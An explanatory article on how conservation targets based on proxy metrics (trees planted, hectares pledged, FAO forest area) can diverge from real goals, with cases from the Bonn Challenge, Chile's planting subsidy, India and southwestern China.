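# How carbon and biodiversity targets fail: proxy metrics in ecosystem management

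## What is a proxy metric, and why can a target spoil it?

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that is hard to measure directly. Much of conservation relies on such metrics. Governments pledge to plant a certain number of trees or protect a certain percentage of their land, companies buy tonnes of carbon stored in forests, and park agencies report how many species live within their boundaries. The goals behind these numbers are broader and vaguer, such as forests that persist or wildlife that survives. A particular value of the metric becomes a target when a government, funder or market rewards people for reaching it or obliges them to. People may then find ways to reach the target that don't advance the goal or even damage it.

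A tally of trees planted can give the same score to two very different hectares. Suppose a restoration group plants 1,000 seedlings of dozens of native species on one hectare and intends to leave them standing, while a pulp company plants 1,000 eucalyptus seedlings on another. Eucalyptus growers in Brazil plough the ground, apply fertilizer and herbicide, and clear-cut the stand 5 to 10 years after planting, according to *Homogenization and impoverishment of taxonomic and functional diversity of ants*. When the company replants, its tally rises to 2,000, although the hectare still has at most 1,000 trees.

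Counting standing trees does not help much. In *Patterns of biodiversity response along a gradient of forest use*, Milheiras, Guedes and colleagues (2020) surveyed six 0.4-hectare tree plots in old-growth forest and six in eucalyptus plantations in eastern Amazonia, and trapped fruit-feeding butterflies and dung beetles near the plots.

| Count by Milheiras and colleagues | Old-growth forest | Eucalyptus plantation |
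|---|---|---|
| Trees | 1,076 | 2,584 |
| Tree species | 216 | 2 |
| Butterflies | 334 | 806 |
| Butterfly species | 42 | 37 |
| Dung beetles | 262 | 110 |
| Dung beetle species | 38 | 19 |

The plantations had more than twice as many trees and more than twice as many butterflies as the old forest, so an official who judged the land by either count would prefer the plantations. These figures show what a tree count leaves out, but not what the restoration group would achieve with its seedlings, because a newly planted hectare may not resemble old-growth forest for decades.

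A much broader comparison supports this. Hua, Bruijnzeel, Meli and colleagues (2022), in *The biodiversity and ecosystem service contributions and trade-offs of forest restoration approaches*, compared 25,950 matched pairs of measurements from 264 studies in 53 countries. Native forests did better than plantations at storing carbon above ground, supplying water, holding soil in place and supporting biodiversity. Plantations did better at producing wood. They are therefore a sensible choice for a company that wants wood, and become a problem only when someone counts their trees toward a forest restoration goal.

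### Why managers rely on proxies

The methods behind the Amazonian figures would be hard to use in a national forest programme. Milheiras and colleagues worked at 24 sites and trapped insects in both the wetter and the drier season. They checked the butterfly traps every 48 hours for six days at a time, and sent beetles to a university for identification. All this work covered three groups of organisms and 9.6 hectares of trees.

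The three groups also showed different patterns. Areas where local people gather Brazil nuts had more butterfly species than old-growth forest (50 versus 42) but far fewer dung beetle species (24 versus 38). When the team left the plantations out of the analysis, diversity in one group no longer reliably correlated with diversity in another. So a manager who surveys only butterflies does not learn much about dung beetles.

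The result of even a careful survey depends on its counting rules, whether or not anyone is gaming them. *Measuring the Conservation Value of Tropical Primary Forests* covered 15 groups of organisms in the Jari region of Amazonia and reported that eucalyptus plantations held 47 percent of the species found in primary forest. Leaving out species recorded only once in the plantations, since they may have been passing through, lowered the figure to 39 percent.

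In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) give general reasons why anyone who steers a complex system ends up using proxies. Many goals cannot be observed directly at a reasonable cost. Nobody can foresee every consequence of an action, so nobody can define a measure that stays accurate in all circumstances. A body that must choose consistently between options has to rank them, which pushes it toward a single scale.

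All three reasons apply strongly to conservation. A funder choosing among forty applications needs a common unit to compare them. Governments that sign a treaty need a quantity that each can report and the others can check. A count of trees planted meets both needs, and either can compile it from nursery invoices alone.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known account of how targets spoil measures comes from monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing the money supply. The British economist Charles Goodhart called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). He later told the wider story in an encyclopedia entry, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, which they could influence only indirectly. Each chose as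 its target a measure of the money supply that had moved steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down.

Some weakening was to be expected, given the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74. But Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the very measures that the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart's law comes from his remark at a 1975 conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. He meant it as a humorous aside, and he said it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

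The version most people quote is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Parker notes in the glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* that Strathern was writing about examination performance. Her wording is catchier than Goodhart's, and stronger because it omits "tend to".

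The American psychologist Donald Campbell arrived at a related law in the same period, while studying how governments evaluate social programmes. Campbell's law is that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in public decisions, the more pressure people will put on it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, a teaching experiment in Texarkana, contractors earned money according to how far pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test, so the scores no longer measured what the pupils knew, and the lessons got worse. Campbell took such cases seriously but admitted that most of the evidence was anecdotal.

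For ecosystems, the second half of Campbell's law is often more serious. A false entry in a planting register misleads the ministry without changing the land. But if landowners clear scrub or grassland to plant trees for a payment, the target has changed the ecosystem.

### Poor measures and spoiled measures

People often use Goodhart's name for two different complaints. One is that a measure was poor from the start, as when tree cover is used to measure stored carbon. *Soil invertebrate diversity loss and functional changes in temperate forest soils* points out that native forests also keep carbon in their undergrowth, litter and soil, and keep it for longer than plantations do. Satellite images of the canopy would not show that difference even if nobody had been paid for tree cover.

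The other complaint is that a measure was reasonably good until people had a reason to raise it. In a district where the only trees are native forest, the number of trees is a fair guide to the amount of forest. If the government then pays landowners a fixed sum per tree, they will tend to plant whatever is cheapest to grow, and the payment makes the tree count a poor guide. Campbell made the same distinction about achievement tests, which could be valuable indicators under ordinary teaching but lost that value when the scores became the aim. In conservation, *Implications of Goodhart's Law for monitoring global biodiversity loss* (Newton, 2011) warned of this danger for an index of extinction risk.

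Better instruments can fix a poor measure, but they may do little for one spoiled by a target, because the people responding to the target can adapt to the new instrument too. Many cases have both faults. A crude number does little harm when it is only reported, and a good deal more when payments depend on it.

John and colleagues say that a proxy comes under pressure when rewards or selection depend on it and there are ways to raise it that do not equally serve the goal. There are many such ways in ecosystems. But they stress that the proxy may drift only partly from the goal, or hardly at all where something keeps it aligned.

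A small model in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows how the same target can help in one place and harm in another. The aim is to maximize the sum of two good things, in amounts x and y. (Neth uses happiness and beauty, but they could be carbon and wildlife.) Resources are limited, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, and neither amount can fall below zero. The best possible total is about 6.64, with x and y equal. If someone maximizes only x because it is easy to measure, x rises to about 4.25 and y falls to zero. The total drops from 6 to 4.25 if they began with 3 of each, but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if they began with 2 of each. By the same reasoning, a target for carbon alone might do some good on a degraded pasture and a lot of damage in an old forest.

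### Compared with what?

Saying that a target helped or harmed means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the project, law or payment. That hypothetical outcome is called the counterfactual.

Suppose a scheme pays a forest owner to log less, and the forest holds 100 tonnes of carbon. Without the scheme, the owner would have cut a few more trees and the forest would have held 95 tonnes. The scheme has therefore yielded 5 tonnes, not 100. Those 5 tonnes have additionality, meaning they would not have existed without the scheme.

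Nobody can measure the forest that would have existed without the scheme, so the people who run the scheme have to assume a figure for it, called the baseline. If they set the baseline at 80 tonnes, the scheme will record a gain of 20, four times the real one. Even if every tree is measured correctly, the assumed baseline alone produces this error. The owner who sells the carbon and an administrator who wants a successful scheme both have reason to prefer a low baseline.

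Comparing the forest before and after the scheme does not solve the problem. If the forest held 110 tonnes at the start, it has lost 10 by the end, and the scheme looks like a failure even though it saved 5. If the forest held 90, it has gained 10, but 5 of those tonnes would have come without any payment.

Researchers usually estimate the counterfactual from similar places that the scheme did not reach. Goodhart's observation relied on a rough version of the same comparison. The money measures that no central bank had targeted were exposed to the same oil shock, and they seemed to remain more reliable than the targeted ones.

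Whether the eucalyptus looks good or bad for wildlife can also depend on what it is compared with. Plantations may shelter native species better than treeless farmland does, as *Homogenization and impoverishment of taxonomic and functional diversity of ants* notes. So a plantation on worn-out pasture could be a modest gain for wildlife, while one on freshly cleared native forest would be a heavy loss.

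### Four questions to ask of any target

Plenty of conservation targets attract criticism, and a bad result near a target does not prove that the target caused it. Four questions help to sort the cases:

1. What was the goal?
2. What was counted?
3. Who responded to the count, and how?
4. What happened to the goal, compared with the counterfactual?

Suppose the pulp company was paid for its hectare under a programme that aimed to restore native forest but counted trees. The answer to the third question depends on what the company would have done without the payment. If it would have planted the same eucalyptus anyway, the programme counted 1,000 trees but the public's money bought no forest. If the payment led the company to clear native regrowth first, the programme still counted 1,000 trees, even though it had destroyed some of the forest it was meant to restore.

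The third question applies to officials as well as landowners. Goodhart noted that authorities who set a target want to show they have met it, and may tolerate manipulation they have noticed.

The fourth question is usually the hardest to answer because it requires evidence from outside the scheme. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) retell a case from English hospitals, which had a target for waiting times in emergency departments. Official figures showed that 90 percent of patients were seen within four hours, but 69 percent of patients surveyed said that they had been. For a forest, getting outside evidence means inspecting it on the ground or in satellite images and comparing it with similar land nearby. Without that evidence, the first three answers can make failure plausible, but they cannot show whether the goal suffered or by how much.

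## Does planting trees to meet a pledge restore forests?

The best-known target for restoring forests is the Bonn Challenge, which the German government and the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) launched in 2011. It aimed to bring 150 million hectares of deforested and degraded land into restoration by 2020, and aims for 350 million by 2030, an area slightly larger than India. Governments and companies join voluntarily by pledging a number of hectares. In 2026 the Bonn Challenge website showed 77 pledges totaling 257 million hectares.

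A pledged hectare need not become forest. The organisers promote "forest landscape restoration", which tries to revive a whole landscape for its wildlife and its people. The list of suitable land uses in Bonn Challenge's *About FLR* includes regenerated forest and wildlife reserves, but also managed plantations and agriculture. This breadth is practical, since few governments could set aside millions of hectares on which nobody earns a living. But a country could therefore meet its pledge in full without regaining any natural forest, meaning forest of mainly native species that has regenerated by itself or that people have restored to resemble such forest. Each country also decides for itself when land is "under restoration", according to Global Forest Review's *Deforestation and Restoration Targets Tracker*.

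### What governments planned to grow

The dispute over these pledges began with a commentary in *Nature*, *Restoring natural forests is the best way to remove atmospheric carbon*. Lewis, Wheeler, Mitchard and colleagues (2019) added up the pledges that 43 tropical and subtropical countries had made under the Bonn Challenge and other schemes, which came to nearly 300 million hectares. Only 24 of the countries had published detailed plans, but those plans covered two-thirds of the area. Governments had assigned 45 percent of it to plantations, 21 percent to agroforestry (growing crops and useful trees together) and 34 percent to natural forest.

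Countries varied widely around the averages. Mongabay reported that plantations made up 98.8 percent of China's planned area and just over 80 percent of Brazil's, while Vietnam assigned 85 percent to natural forest and India 62.5 percent.

Lewis and colleagues then estimated how much extra carbon the full 350 million hectares would store by 2100 under different uses.

| Use of the 350 million hectares | Extra carbon by 2100 (billion tonnes) |
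|---|---|
| All natural forest | 42 |
| Mix in the published plans, with the natural forest protected | 16 |
| All agroforestry | 6.8 |
| Same mix, but natural forest gives way to bioenergy crops after 2050 | 3 |
| All plantation | 1.1 |

In the protected mix, the third of the land under natural forest would supply nearly nine-tenths of the carbon.

Nature4Climate's *The Bonn Challenge Ramping up land and forest restoration* (2019) seems to contradict the worry about plantations. It put commercial plantations at only 2.2 percent of the restoration activities documented by then. Both this figure and the 45 percent from Lewis and colleagues could be right, because Lewis and colleagues looked at what governments planned, while the 2.2 percent refers to work already recorded. The sources may also classify plantations differently. A Bonn Challenge review of national climate plans lists about 52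 million hectares under a separate heading, "planted forests and woodlots", and some of that area could be plantations. The 45 percent is therefore good evidence of what governments intended in the late 2010s, but much weaker evidence of what anyone has planted since.

### Why harvested plantations store so little

A rough calculation shows where the gap in carbon comes from. According to Lewis and colleagues, fast-growing plantation trees absorb up to 5 tonnes of carbon per hectare a year, and owners typically fell them every 10 to 20 years. A hectare that grows at that rate for 10 years holds 50 tonnes just before felling, but averages only about 25 over the cycle, however many times the owner replants. If the scrub cleared for planting held 20 tonnes, the average gain is only about 5.

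A protected natural forest keeps accumulating carbon for decades. Lewis and colleagues estimate that it gains an average of 120 tonnes per hectare by 2100, compared with 19 for agroforestry and 3 for plantations.

The gap would narrow if owners felled less often. At the same growth rate, a 20-year cycle would double the average stock to 50 tonnes. The gap would also narrow if the carbon stayed in the harvested wood. Lewis and colleagues assumed that it returns to the air, because most of this wood becomes paper and chipboard. If a fifth of each 50-tonne harvest went into beams that last 50 years, and harvests came every 10 years, beams from five harvests would be in use at once, holding another 50 tonnes per hectare of plantation. Lewis and colleagues mention both options, but expect them to make plantations less profitable.

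*Carbon accumulation is a key but incomplete criterion for restoring tree cover* compiles 4,756 observations of carbon in single-species plantations. It suggests that long-lived timber may allow some plantations to do more for the climate than unharvested forest, though it calls the fate of the carbon an open question. Carbon accumulation also varied fourfold with the genus of tree, so a single average for all plantations is crude.

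Whether plantations or regenerating forests store more carbon also depends on when it is measured. Charlotte Wheeler, one of Lewis's co-authors, told Mongabay-India that short-rotation monocultures take up carbon faster than regenerating forest, which makes them appealing in the short term. A government that measured its carbon in 2030, when the pledges fall due, might well find that its plantations had stored more, but by 2100 the order would probably have reversed. *Grounding nature-based climate solutions in sound biodiversity science* (Seddon, Turner and colleagues, 2018) adds that monocultures withstand pests and extreme weather less well than diverse stands, so the carbon in them is less secure.

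### How much land is under restoration?

Estimates of the area under restoration published in 2025 and 2026 differed widely between organizations. In October 2026, UNEP's *Nature is making a comeback, but the world must move faster* (2026) announced a total of 252 million hectares in 149 countries, covering every kind of ecosystem, including rivers and coasts. In August, IUCN had counted 124.3 million hectares of land, about a tenth of the 1.2 billion that countries have promised under four UN frameworks. Outlook Business' *World Off Track to Meet 2030 Zero Deforestation Goal by 63%* reports that a 2025 assessment found at least 10.6 million hectares when it looked only at deforested and degraded land under active restoration.

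Differences in scope explain part of this spread, but probably not all of it. The UN total includes 127.4 million hectares in China, according to Reuters' *World is far behind on ecosystem restoration target, UN says* (2026). IUCN found only 38.8 million hectares in all of East Asia, according to DevelopmentAid's *Countries call for integrated land, climate and biodiversity action at UNCCD COP17* (2026). However, the IUCN study's lead author said its global results were a lower bound.

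The wording also gets stronger as the figures are repeated. DevelopmentAid described IUCN's 124.3 million hectares as land "under restoration, rehabilitation or improved management", and most of the South Asian share came from farming and land productivity projects. Farge (2026), in *Countries fall far short of pledges to restore stricken land, report shows*, wrote that countries "have restored" the same area.

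Satellite data can be used to check what governments report, but it is also hard to distinguish plantations from restored natural forest this way. Global Forest Review tracks restoration by measuring where woody vegetation grew from under five metres tall in 2000 to at least five metres in 2020. New plantations count, and so can old ones that were felled and replanted, while slow-growing natural forest may not have reached five metres yet. Global Forest Review describes the measure as an imperfect proxy that probably overestimates restoration.

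Matthew Fagan of the University of Maryland and colleagues trained an algorithm on more than 600,000 known sites to tell plantations from natural forest. They found that plantations made up about two-thirds of the growth in tropical tree cover between 2000 and 2012, Mongabay-India reported. Most of that growth came before the Bonn Challenge, so the pledges cannot have caused it, but it shows what governments and companies tended to plant when left to choose.

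Countries have made far larger promises in their climate plans. In the Land Gap Report 2025, researchers led by the University of Melbourne calculated that the carbon removal in these pledges would require 1.01 billion hectares of land, up from 990 million in the 2023 update, according to Third World Network's *Land Gap Report 2025* (2025). The researchers consider this far beyond what is feasible. They also estimated that under current pledges the world would still be clearing 4 million hectares of forest a year in 2030 and degrading another 16 million. A government can report new trees as progress while it continues to lose old forest, and the new trees may take decades to make up for the carbon released by that loss.

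### Chile's planting subsidy

None of these counts measures the effect of a planting incentive. Chile's Decree Law 701 provides better evidence. From 1974 to 2012, it paid landowners 75 percent of the cost of afforestation, or establishing trees on land that was not forest. The law barred subsidies on some land that had originally been forested, but enforcement was lax. Some owners got around the rule by temporarily converting native forest to farmland before planting trees on it.

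Between 1986 and 2011 Chile's plantations doubled in area and its native forest shrank by 13 percent. Not all of this can be attributed to the subsidy, because timber was profitable and many owners would have planted without it.

To separate the two influences, a team including researchers from the University of California, Santa Barbara, modelled landowners' choices. emLab's *Impacts of payments for reforestation and afforestation* summarizes the work. The team sampled more than 100,000 points, one kilometre apart, on satellite maps for 1986, 2001 and 2011. At each point, they estimated what the owner could earn from a plantation, farming or cutting fuelwood in native forest. They then used owners' actual land-use changes to estimate how strongly earnings, land quality and region affected those choices.

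The model gives each possible use a score, V, which rises with the expected earnings and also reflects how hard it is to convert the land from its current use. The probability that an owner chooses a plantation is

e^V(plantation) ÷ [e^V(plantation) + e^V(native forest) + e^V(shrub) + e^V(farmland)]

A subsidy raises the score for plantations, which makes owners more likely to choose them. The team ran the model 1,000 times for each of three scenarios. In the first, owners could collect the subsidy on any land, roughly as happened in practice. The second had no subsidy and served as the counterfactual. In the third, owners could collect the subsidy, but not for replacing native forest.

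| Simulated change, 1986–2011 | Subsidy on any land | No subsidy | Subsidy, native forest excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plantations (thousand hectares) | +1,266 | +1,225 | +1,254 |
| Native forest (thousand hectares) | −260 | −248 | −249 |
| Carbon above ground (thousand tonnes) | +9,399 | +9,445 | +10,018 |

The subsidy accounts for only 42,000 hectares of new plantation, or 3.28 percent of the expansion. In the simulations, owners converted 337,000 hectares of native forest to plantation with the subsidy and 324,000 hectares without it, so about 96 percent of this conversion would have happened anyway.

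This was an expensive way for the government to get trees. It paid US$408 million for 912,000 hectares, an average of $447 per hectare. Because so few of those hectares were additional, each additional hectare cost about 30 times as much.

The subsidy had a small effect, and about three in ten of the extra plantation hectares replaced native forest. As a result, the subsidy changed the carbon stored above ground by −46,000 tonnes, give or take 87,000, which is indistinguishable from zero. If officials had enforced a ban on converting native forest, the subsidy would have added 573,000 tonnes, give or take 84,000, and the ban would have prevented 78 percent of the estimated loss of species richness (the number of species in a place).

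An official could not have seen this difference by counting trees. The subsidy for planting on any land produced 12,000 more hectares of plantation than the version with the ban, so an official judging by hectares planted would have preferred the version without the ban. If native forest is counted too, the two policies produce almost the same total area of forest.

The team had no records of which properties received payments, so they assumed that owners respond to a subsidy as they would to any equal rise in profit. They left out carbon in soil and wood products. The simulations begin 12 years after the law did, and local studies recorded widespread conversion of native forest in the 1970s and 1980s, so the law's full effect was probably larger. The margins of error are for the average of 1,000 runs, and any single run could differ from that average by much more.

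### Planting in northern India

Chile's owners did grow trees, but in India there is some doubt about even that. According to Asianet Newsable (2026), India's second progress report on the Bonn Challenge records 21.76 million hectares restored between 2011 and 2020, about 84 percent of the country's target. This total does not show how much forest now stands on that land.

In their 2021 paper *Limited effects of tree planting on forest canopy cover and rural livelihoods in Northern India*, Coleman and colleagues studied decades of government planting in the Himalayan state of Himachal Pradesh. Using satellite images, they found that planting had not, on average, increased the share of land under dense canopy, and that it had shifted the mix of trees somewhat away from the broadleaved species that local people value. Households surveyed reported little direct use of the planted trees.

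One state cannot represent the whole country, and some of this planting predates the Bonn Challenge. But the programmes ran long enough that a dense canopy should have appeared if the trees had survived and filled in open ground. A count of seedlings or hectares planted would still have shown steady progress.

### Where plantations make sense

In the global comparison by Hua and colleagues, plantations beat native forests only at producing wood. They fell furthest behind in erosion control and biodiversity, and young, simple plantations in dry regions did especially badly.

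Whether plantations or natural forests hold more carbon depends on the region. In central Chile, around Valparaíso and O'Higgins, intensively managed plantations hold more carbon than the natural forest of small, tough-leaved trees. Further south, the rainforests of Los Ríos hold an average of 146 tonnes of carbon per hectare above ground, while nearby plantations average 37 over the harvest cycle. A national rule that favoured either type everywhere would lose carbon in one of these regions.

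Defenders of plantations also argue that they supply timber that loggers would otherwise cut from natural forests. Wheeler accepts this as a reason to count some plantations toward restoration targets. But as Chile shows, the profits that make plantation timber plentiful also give owners a reason to clear native forest and plant there. Whether plantations spare natural forests therefore depends on someone preventing owners from clearing them.

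Timber sales from plantation trees can also help pay for native ones. Pedro Brancalion of the University of São Paulo and colleagues planted eucalyptus among native trees in Brazil's Atlantic Forest and sold the timber. According to Mongabay-India, the sales could cover 45 to 75 percent of the cost of planting and maintaining the native trees within five years, without harming the regrowth beneath. Restoration projects often lack money, so this is a serious argument for eucalyptus as a temporary crop. Brancalion nevertheless thinks industrial timber plantations should not count as ecosystem restoration.

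The effect of planting trees depends largely on what they replace. Fagan considers abandoned, grass-covered pasture the best place in the tropics for a monoculture, because planting there displaces neither farmers nor forest wildlife. Costa Rica's subsidized plantations mostly replaced pasture. In Cambodia, the government granted a company 34,000 hectares at Prey Lang for a reforestation project meant to reduce greenhouse gases. Residents and scientists say the company cleared diverse rainforest there and planted acacia.

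## How can forest area grow while natural forest shrinks?

When a company clears rainforest and plants acacia, as at Prey Lang, the country's official forest area can stay the same. Most countries report their forests using the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) definition, which counts both rainforest and acacia plantations as forest. A country can therefore lose natural forest every year and truthfully report a stable or growing total.

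### What counts as forest

The FAO defines forest as land spanning more than 0.5 hectares, with trees taller than 5 metres and a canopy covering more than 10 percent of the ground. Young trees that could reach the height and canopy thresholds where they stand also count. Land used mainly for farming or buildings is not forest, even if its trees meet these thresholds.

FAO counts rubber and timber plantations as forest, along with "temporarily unstocked areas", such as a clear-cut eucalyptus plantation awaiting replanting. According to *When is a forest a forest?* (Chazdon, Brancalion and colleagues, 2016), Christmas tree plantations also count, but oil palm plantations, olive groves and fruit orchards do not.

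Satellite measures of "tree cover" ignore land use. World Resources Institute's *Data & Methods* defines tree cover as woody vegetation at least 5 metres tall with a canopy density of at least 30 percent. This definition counts oil palm and apple orchards but excludes sparsely wooded savanna and bare land awaiting replanting.

| Change on the ground | FAO forest area | Satellite tree cover | Natural forest |
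|---|---|---|---|
| Timber plantation felled and replanted | No change | Loss, then gain | No change |
| Natural forest replaced by eucalyptus | No change | Loss, then gain | Loss |
| Natural forest replaced by oil palm | Loss | Loss, then gain | Loss |
| Rubber replaced by oil palm | Loss | Loss, then gain | No change |

Tree cover changes the same way in all four cases, so on its own it cannot show whether anyone has cleared natural forest. The FAO measure is misleading in two of them.

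### Net and gross change

Suppose a country has 100 units of natural forest. Farmers clear 10 for cropland, and a company plants 12 units of eucalyptus on old pasture. The country now has 102 units of forest and reports a net gain of 2 (12 planted minus 10 cleared), although its natural forest has shrunk to 90. Gross figures, which list gains and losses separately, would at least show that 10 units were cleared.

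Now suppose the company clears the 10 units itself, plants eucalyptus in their place and adds another 2 units on pasture. The country again ends up with 90 units of natural forest and 12 of plantation. But FAO counts deforestation only when forest land is converted to another use. Even the gross figures therefore show no deforestation and an expansion of 2 units, and the loss of natural forest appears only if it is counted separately.

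Chazdon and colleagues report that total forest cover on the Chinese island of Hainan stayed the same between 1988 and 2005, while natural forest shrank by 22 percent and rubber and pulp plantations grew more than fivefold.

### The 2025 global assessment

FAO compiles a Global Forest Resources Assessment every five years, mostly from figures that governments supply. The 2025 edition put the world's forests at 4.14 billion hectares, about a third of all land. Naturally regenerating forest made up 3.83 billion hectares and planted forest about 312 million, according to UN-REDD's *Global deforestation slows, but forests remain under pressure, FAO report shows* (2025).

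Total forest area is still falling. The table combines rates from UN-REDD with others from Dwyer (2025), in *UN report*. The expansion for the 1990s and the net loss for 2000–2015 are calculated by subtraction.

| Million hectares a year | 1990–2000 | 2000–2015 | 2015–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deforestation | 17.6 | 13.6 | 10.9 |
| Forest expansion | 6.9 | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| Net loss | 10.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 |

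Net figures can hide improvements as well as losses. After 2015, annual deforestation fell by 2.7 million hectares, but annual net forest loss rose slightly because forest expansion slowed even more.

Naturally regenerating forest shrank by 324 million hectares between 1990 and 2025. The annual net losses for all forest add up to only about 204 million hectares, so planted forest must have grown by roughly 120 million, an area about the size of South Africa. In the total, this growth offsets more than a third of the decline in naturally regenerating forest. That decline has slowed recently. Planted forest has expanded in every region since 1990, but its global growth slowed in the last decade.

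These categories describe how the trees got there, and match natural forest only roughly. Naturally regenerating forest includes stands that loggers have badly degraded. Planted forest includes trees that people planted to restore an ecosystem. FAO distinguishes these from "plantation forest", its term for intensively managed stands of one or two species in which the trees are all about the same age. The assessment also reports primary forest, which covers at least 1.18 billion hectares and is disappearing at half the rate of the early 2000s.

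Governments may revise their old figures for each new edition, so FAO warns against comparing one edition with another. The trends here all come from the 2025 edition.

### India's forest statistics

In the 2025 assessment, India ranked ninth in total forest area and third in annual gain. Its environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, called the result a "reason to rejoice for all Indians", according to Scroll's *India moves up to ninth place globally in total forest area*.

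The Forest Survey of India, the government agency that maps the country's forests, announced that forest cover had grown by nearly 5 percent in a decade. In *Cryptic destruction of India's native forests* (2010), Puyravaud, Davidar and Laurance called this technically accurate but misleading, because the survey's analysis of satellite images did not separate native forest from plantations. They estimated that plantations had been expanding by about 15,400 square kilometres a year since the early 1990s.

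India had about 650,000 square kilometres of forest cover, so a 5 percent gain is roughly 33,000 square kilometres. Ten years of new plantations would add 154,000. If the survey counted them all as forest, other forest must have shrunk by about 121,000 square kilometres, nearly a fifth of the country's forest cover.

The implied loss depends heavily on how many of the plantations succeeded. If half did, it falls to 44,000 square kilometres, and if only a fifth did, it disappears. Planting in Himachal Pradesh had poor results, so failure on that scale is conceivable. A large hidden loss is therefore plausible, but the calculation cannot determine its size.

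The Forest Survey recorded 715,343 square kilometres of forest for 2023, or 21.76 percent of the country, up from 642,401 in 1987. The survey counts any land of more than one hectare with at least 10 percent canopy, whatever its use, including orchards, bamboo and palm plantations. Its definition is therefore closer to a measure of tree cover than the FAO's is. The survey adopted this definition only in 2001, so the 1987 figure may not be comparable.

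Global Forest Watch, a satellite monitoring platform, found much less forest in India, 440,000 square kilometres in 2020, according to the news site CarbonCopy. Different thresholds could explain much of this gap, because a 30 percent minimum for canopy would exclude a lot of what India classes as open forest. A disagreement within the Indian government is harder to explain this way. CarbonCopy reports that the state-owned National Remote Sensing Centre finds 75,000 square kilometres less forest than the Forest Survey does, and that it finds forest area shrinking while the survey finds it growing.

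Global Forest Watch's *What's Happening In India's Forests?* provides more direct evidence of loss. It estimates that India has lost 334,000 hectares (3,340 square kilometres) of humid primary forest since 2001. This is far less than the rough calculation above implies, but the estimate covers only mature humid forest in patches larger than five hectares.

Plantations did not necessarily cause the loss of natural forest. Puyravaud and colleagues mainly blamed rural people's collection of fuelwood, according to Current Conservation's *India's increasing forest cover*. If they are right, plantations offset the loss in the statistics but did not cause it. India's total looks more like a poor measure of natural forest than a measure distorted by a target.

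### Apparent recovery in southwestern China

China's government has promoted tree planting on a huge scale. Its forest inventory shows tree cover rising from 12 percent of the country in 1981 to 21.4 percent in 2013. One of the main programmes, Grain for Green, has paid farmers since 1999 to stop cultivating sloping land and plant trees on it to reduce soil erosion. Another, begun in 1998, is meant to protect and regenerate native forest.

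In *Tree plantations displacing native forests*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2018) examined what grew in a part of Sichuan province that both programmes covered. They classified satellite images from 2000 and 2015 with an algorithm trained on field surveys and high-resolution images.

| Land cover (square kilometres) | 2000 | 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native forest | 2,101 | 1,963 | −138 |
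| Mixed plantations | 2,733 | 3,626 | +894 |
| Single-species plantations | 1,221 | 2,400 | +1,179 |
| All tree cover | 6,055 | 7,990 | +1,935 |
| Cropland | 8,588 | 6,574 | −2,014 |

Tree cover grew by 32 percent, while native forest shrank by 6.6 percent. Plantations replaced 92 percent of the lost cropland, and native forest replaced only 1.8 percent.

The growth of plantations is well supported, but the reported 6.6 percent net loss of native forest lies within the mapping error. About 22 percent of the land mapped as native forest in 2000, and 15 percent in 2015, was something else. Correcting for mapping errors changes the loss to a gain, from about 1,750 to 1,900 square kilometres (converted from pixel counts in the study's supplement). Plantations still account for about 94 percent of the growth in tree cover.

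Interviews provide separate evidence that people cleared native forest. Of 82 households that answered the question, 37 said they had converted some on their own land since 1999, and another 13 had converted scrubland, which was probably degraded forest. All of them replaced it with plantations. Among the 51 households that gave reasons for converting forest, 49 percent cited profit and 25.5 percent cited government encouragement, which could range from rules to free seedlings. The most common reason for not converting forest was a lack of labour or money.

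All the households surveyed took part in Grain for Green and lived near large plantations, so their answers cannot be used to estimate a rate of clearing for the whole region. Hua and colleagues also could not isolate the effect of the programmes, because officials refused to tell them where each one had operated. It is therefore unclear how much native forest would have been lost without the programmes.

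Whether the plantations count as a success also depends on the goal. Grain for Green set out to reduce erosion, and the plantations may well hold soil better than the ploughed slopes they replaced. For wildlife, Hua and colleagues compare them with the native forest that could have regrown on the same land, and by that standard the region missed a large opportunity.

### Why one broad definition persists

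FAO adopted its first definition of forest in 1948, when governments feared a shortage of wood after the Second World War. It made sense to include plantations and land where trees had been felled when estimating how much timber countries could harvest. Governments and campaigners later used the same statistics to judge conservation.

In 2017 nearly 200 organisations signed a letter asking FAO to stop counting plantations as forest. FAO's Anssi Pekkarinen replied that a broad definition suits most countries and allows consistent reporting, according to Mongabay's *In defining plantations as forest, FAO attracts criticism* (2017). He said FAO had no plans to change its definition, which many governments also use for their own data.

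Consistent definitions matter because changing one can add or remove forest on paper. Around 2000, FAO lowered its thresholds for forest from 20 to 10 percent canopy cover, from 7 to 5 metres in tree height and from 1 to 0.5 hectares in area. This raised the estimate of the world's forest area by 300 million hectares, including 118 million in Australia.

Distinguishing plantations from natural forest also costs money because it requires field surveys or specially trained software, though algorithms like the one Fagan's team trained are making it easier.

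Governments have their own interests in how forest is defined. Robin Chazdon told Mongabay that countries were "taking advantage of the vagueness of the definition", though she did not think FAO was to blame. Some countries have changed their definitions for money. Under a UN scheme that financed tree planting on land without forest, India, Peru, Uganda and several others raised the minimum canopy cover in their legal definitions, so sparse woodland no longer counted as forest and more land became eligible for planting. Chazdon and colleagues note that few projects followed, but the reclassified woodland became easier to convert to other uses.

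Some critics want natural forest reported separately, and FAO already does this in part, with figures for naturally regenerating, planted and primary forest. But the UN's Sustainable Development Goals still use total forest area as a share of land. A second indicator, for sustainable forest management, covers area change, biomass, legal protection, management plans and certification, but none of these five measures separates natural forest from plantations.

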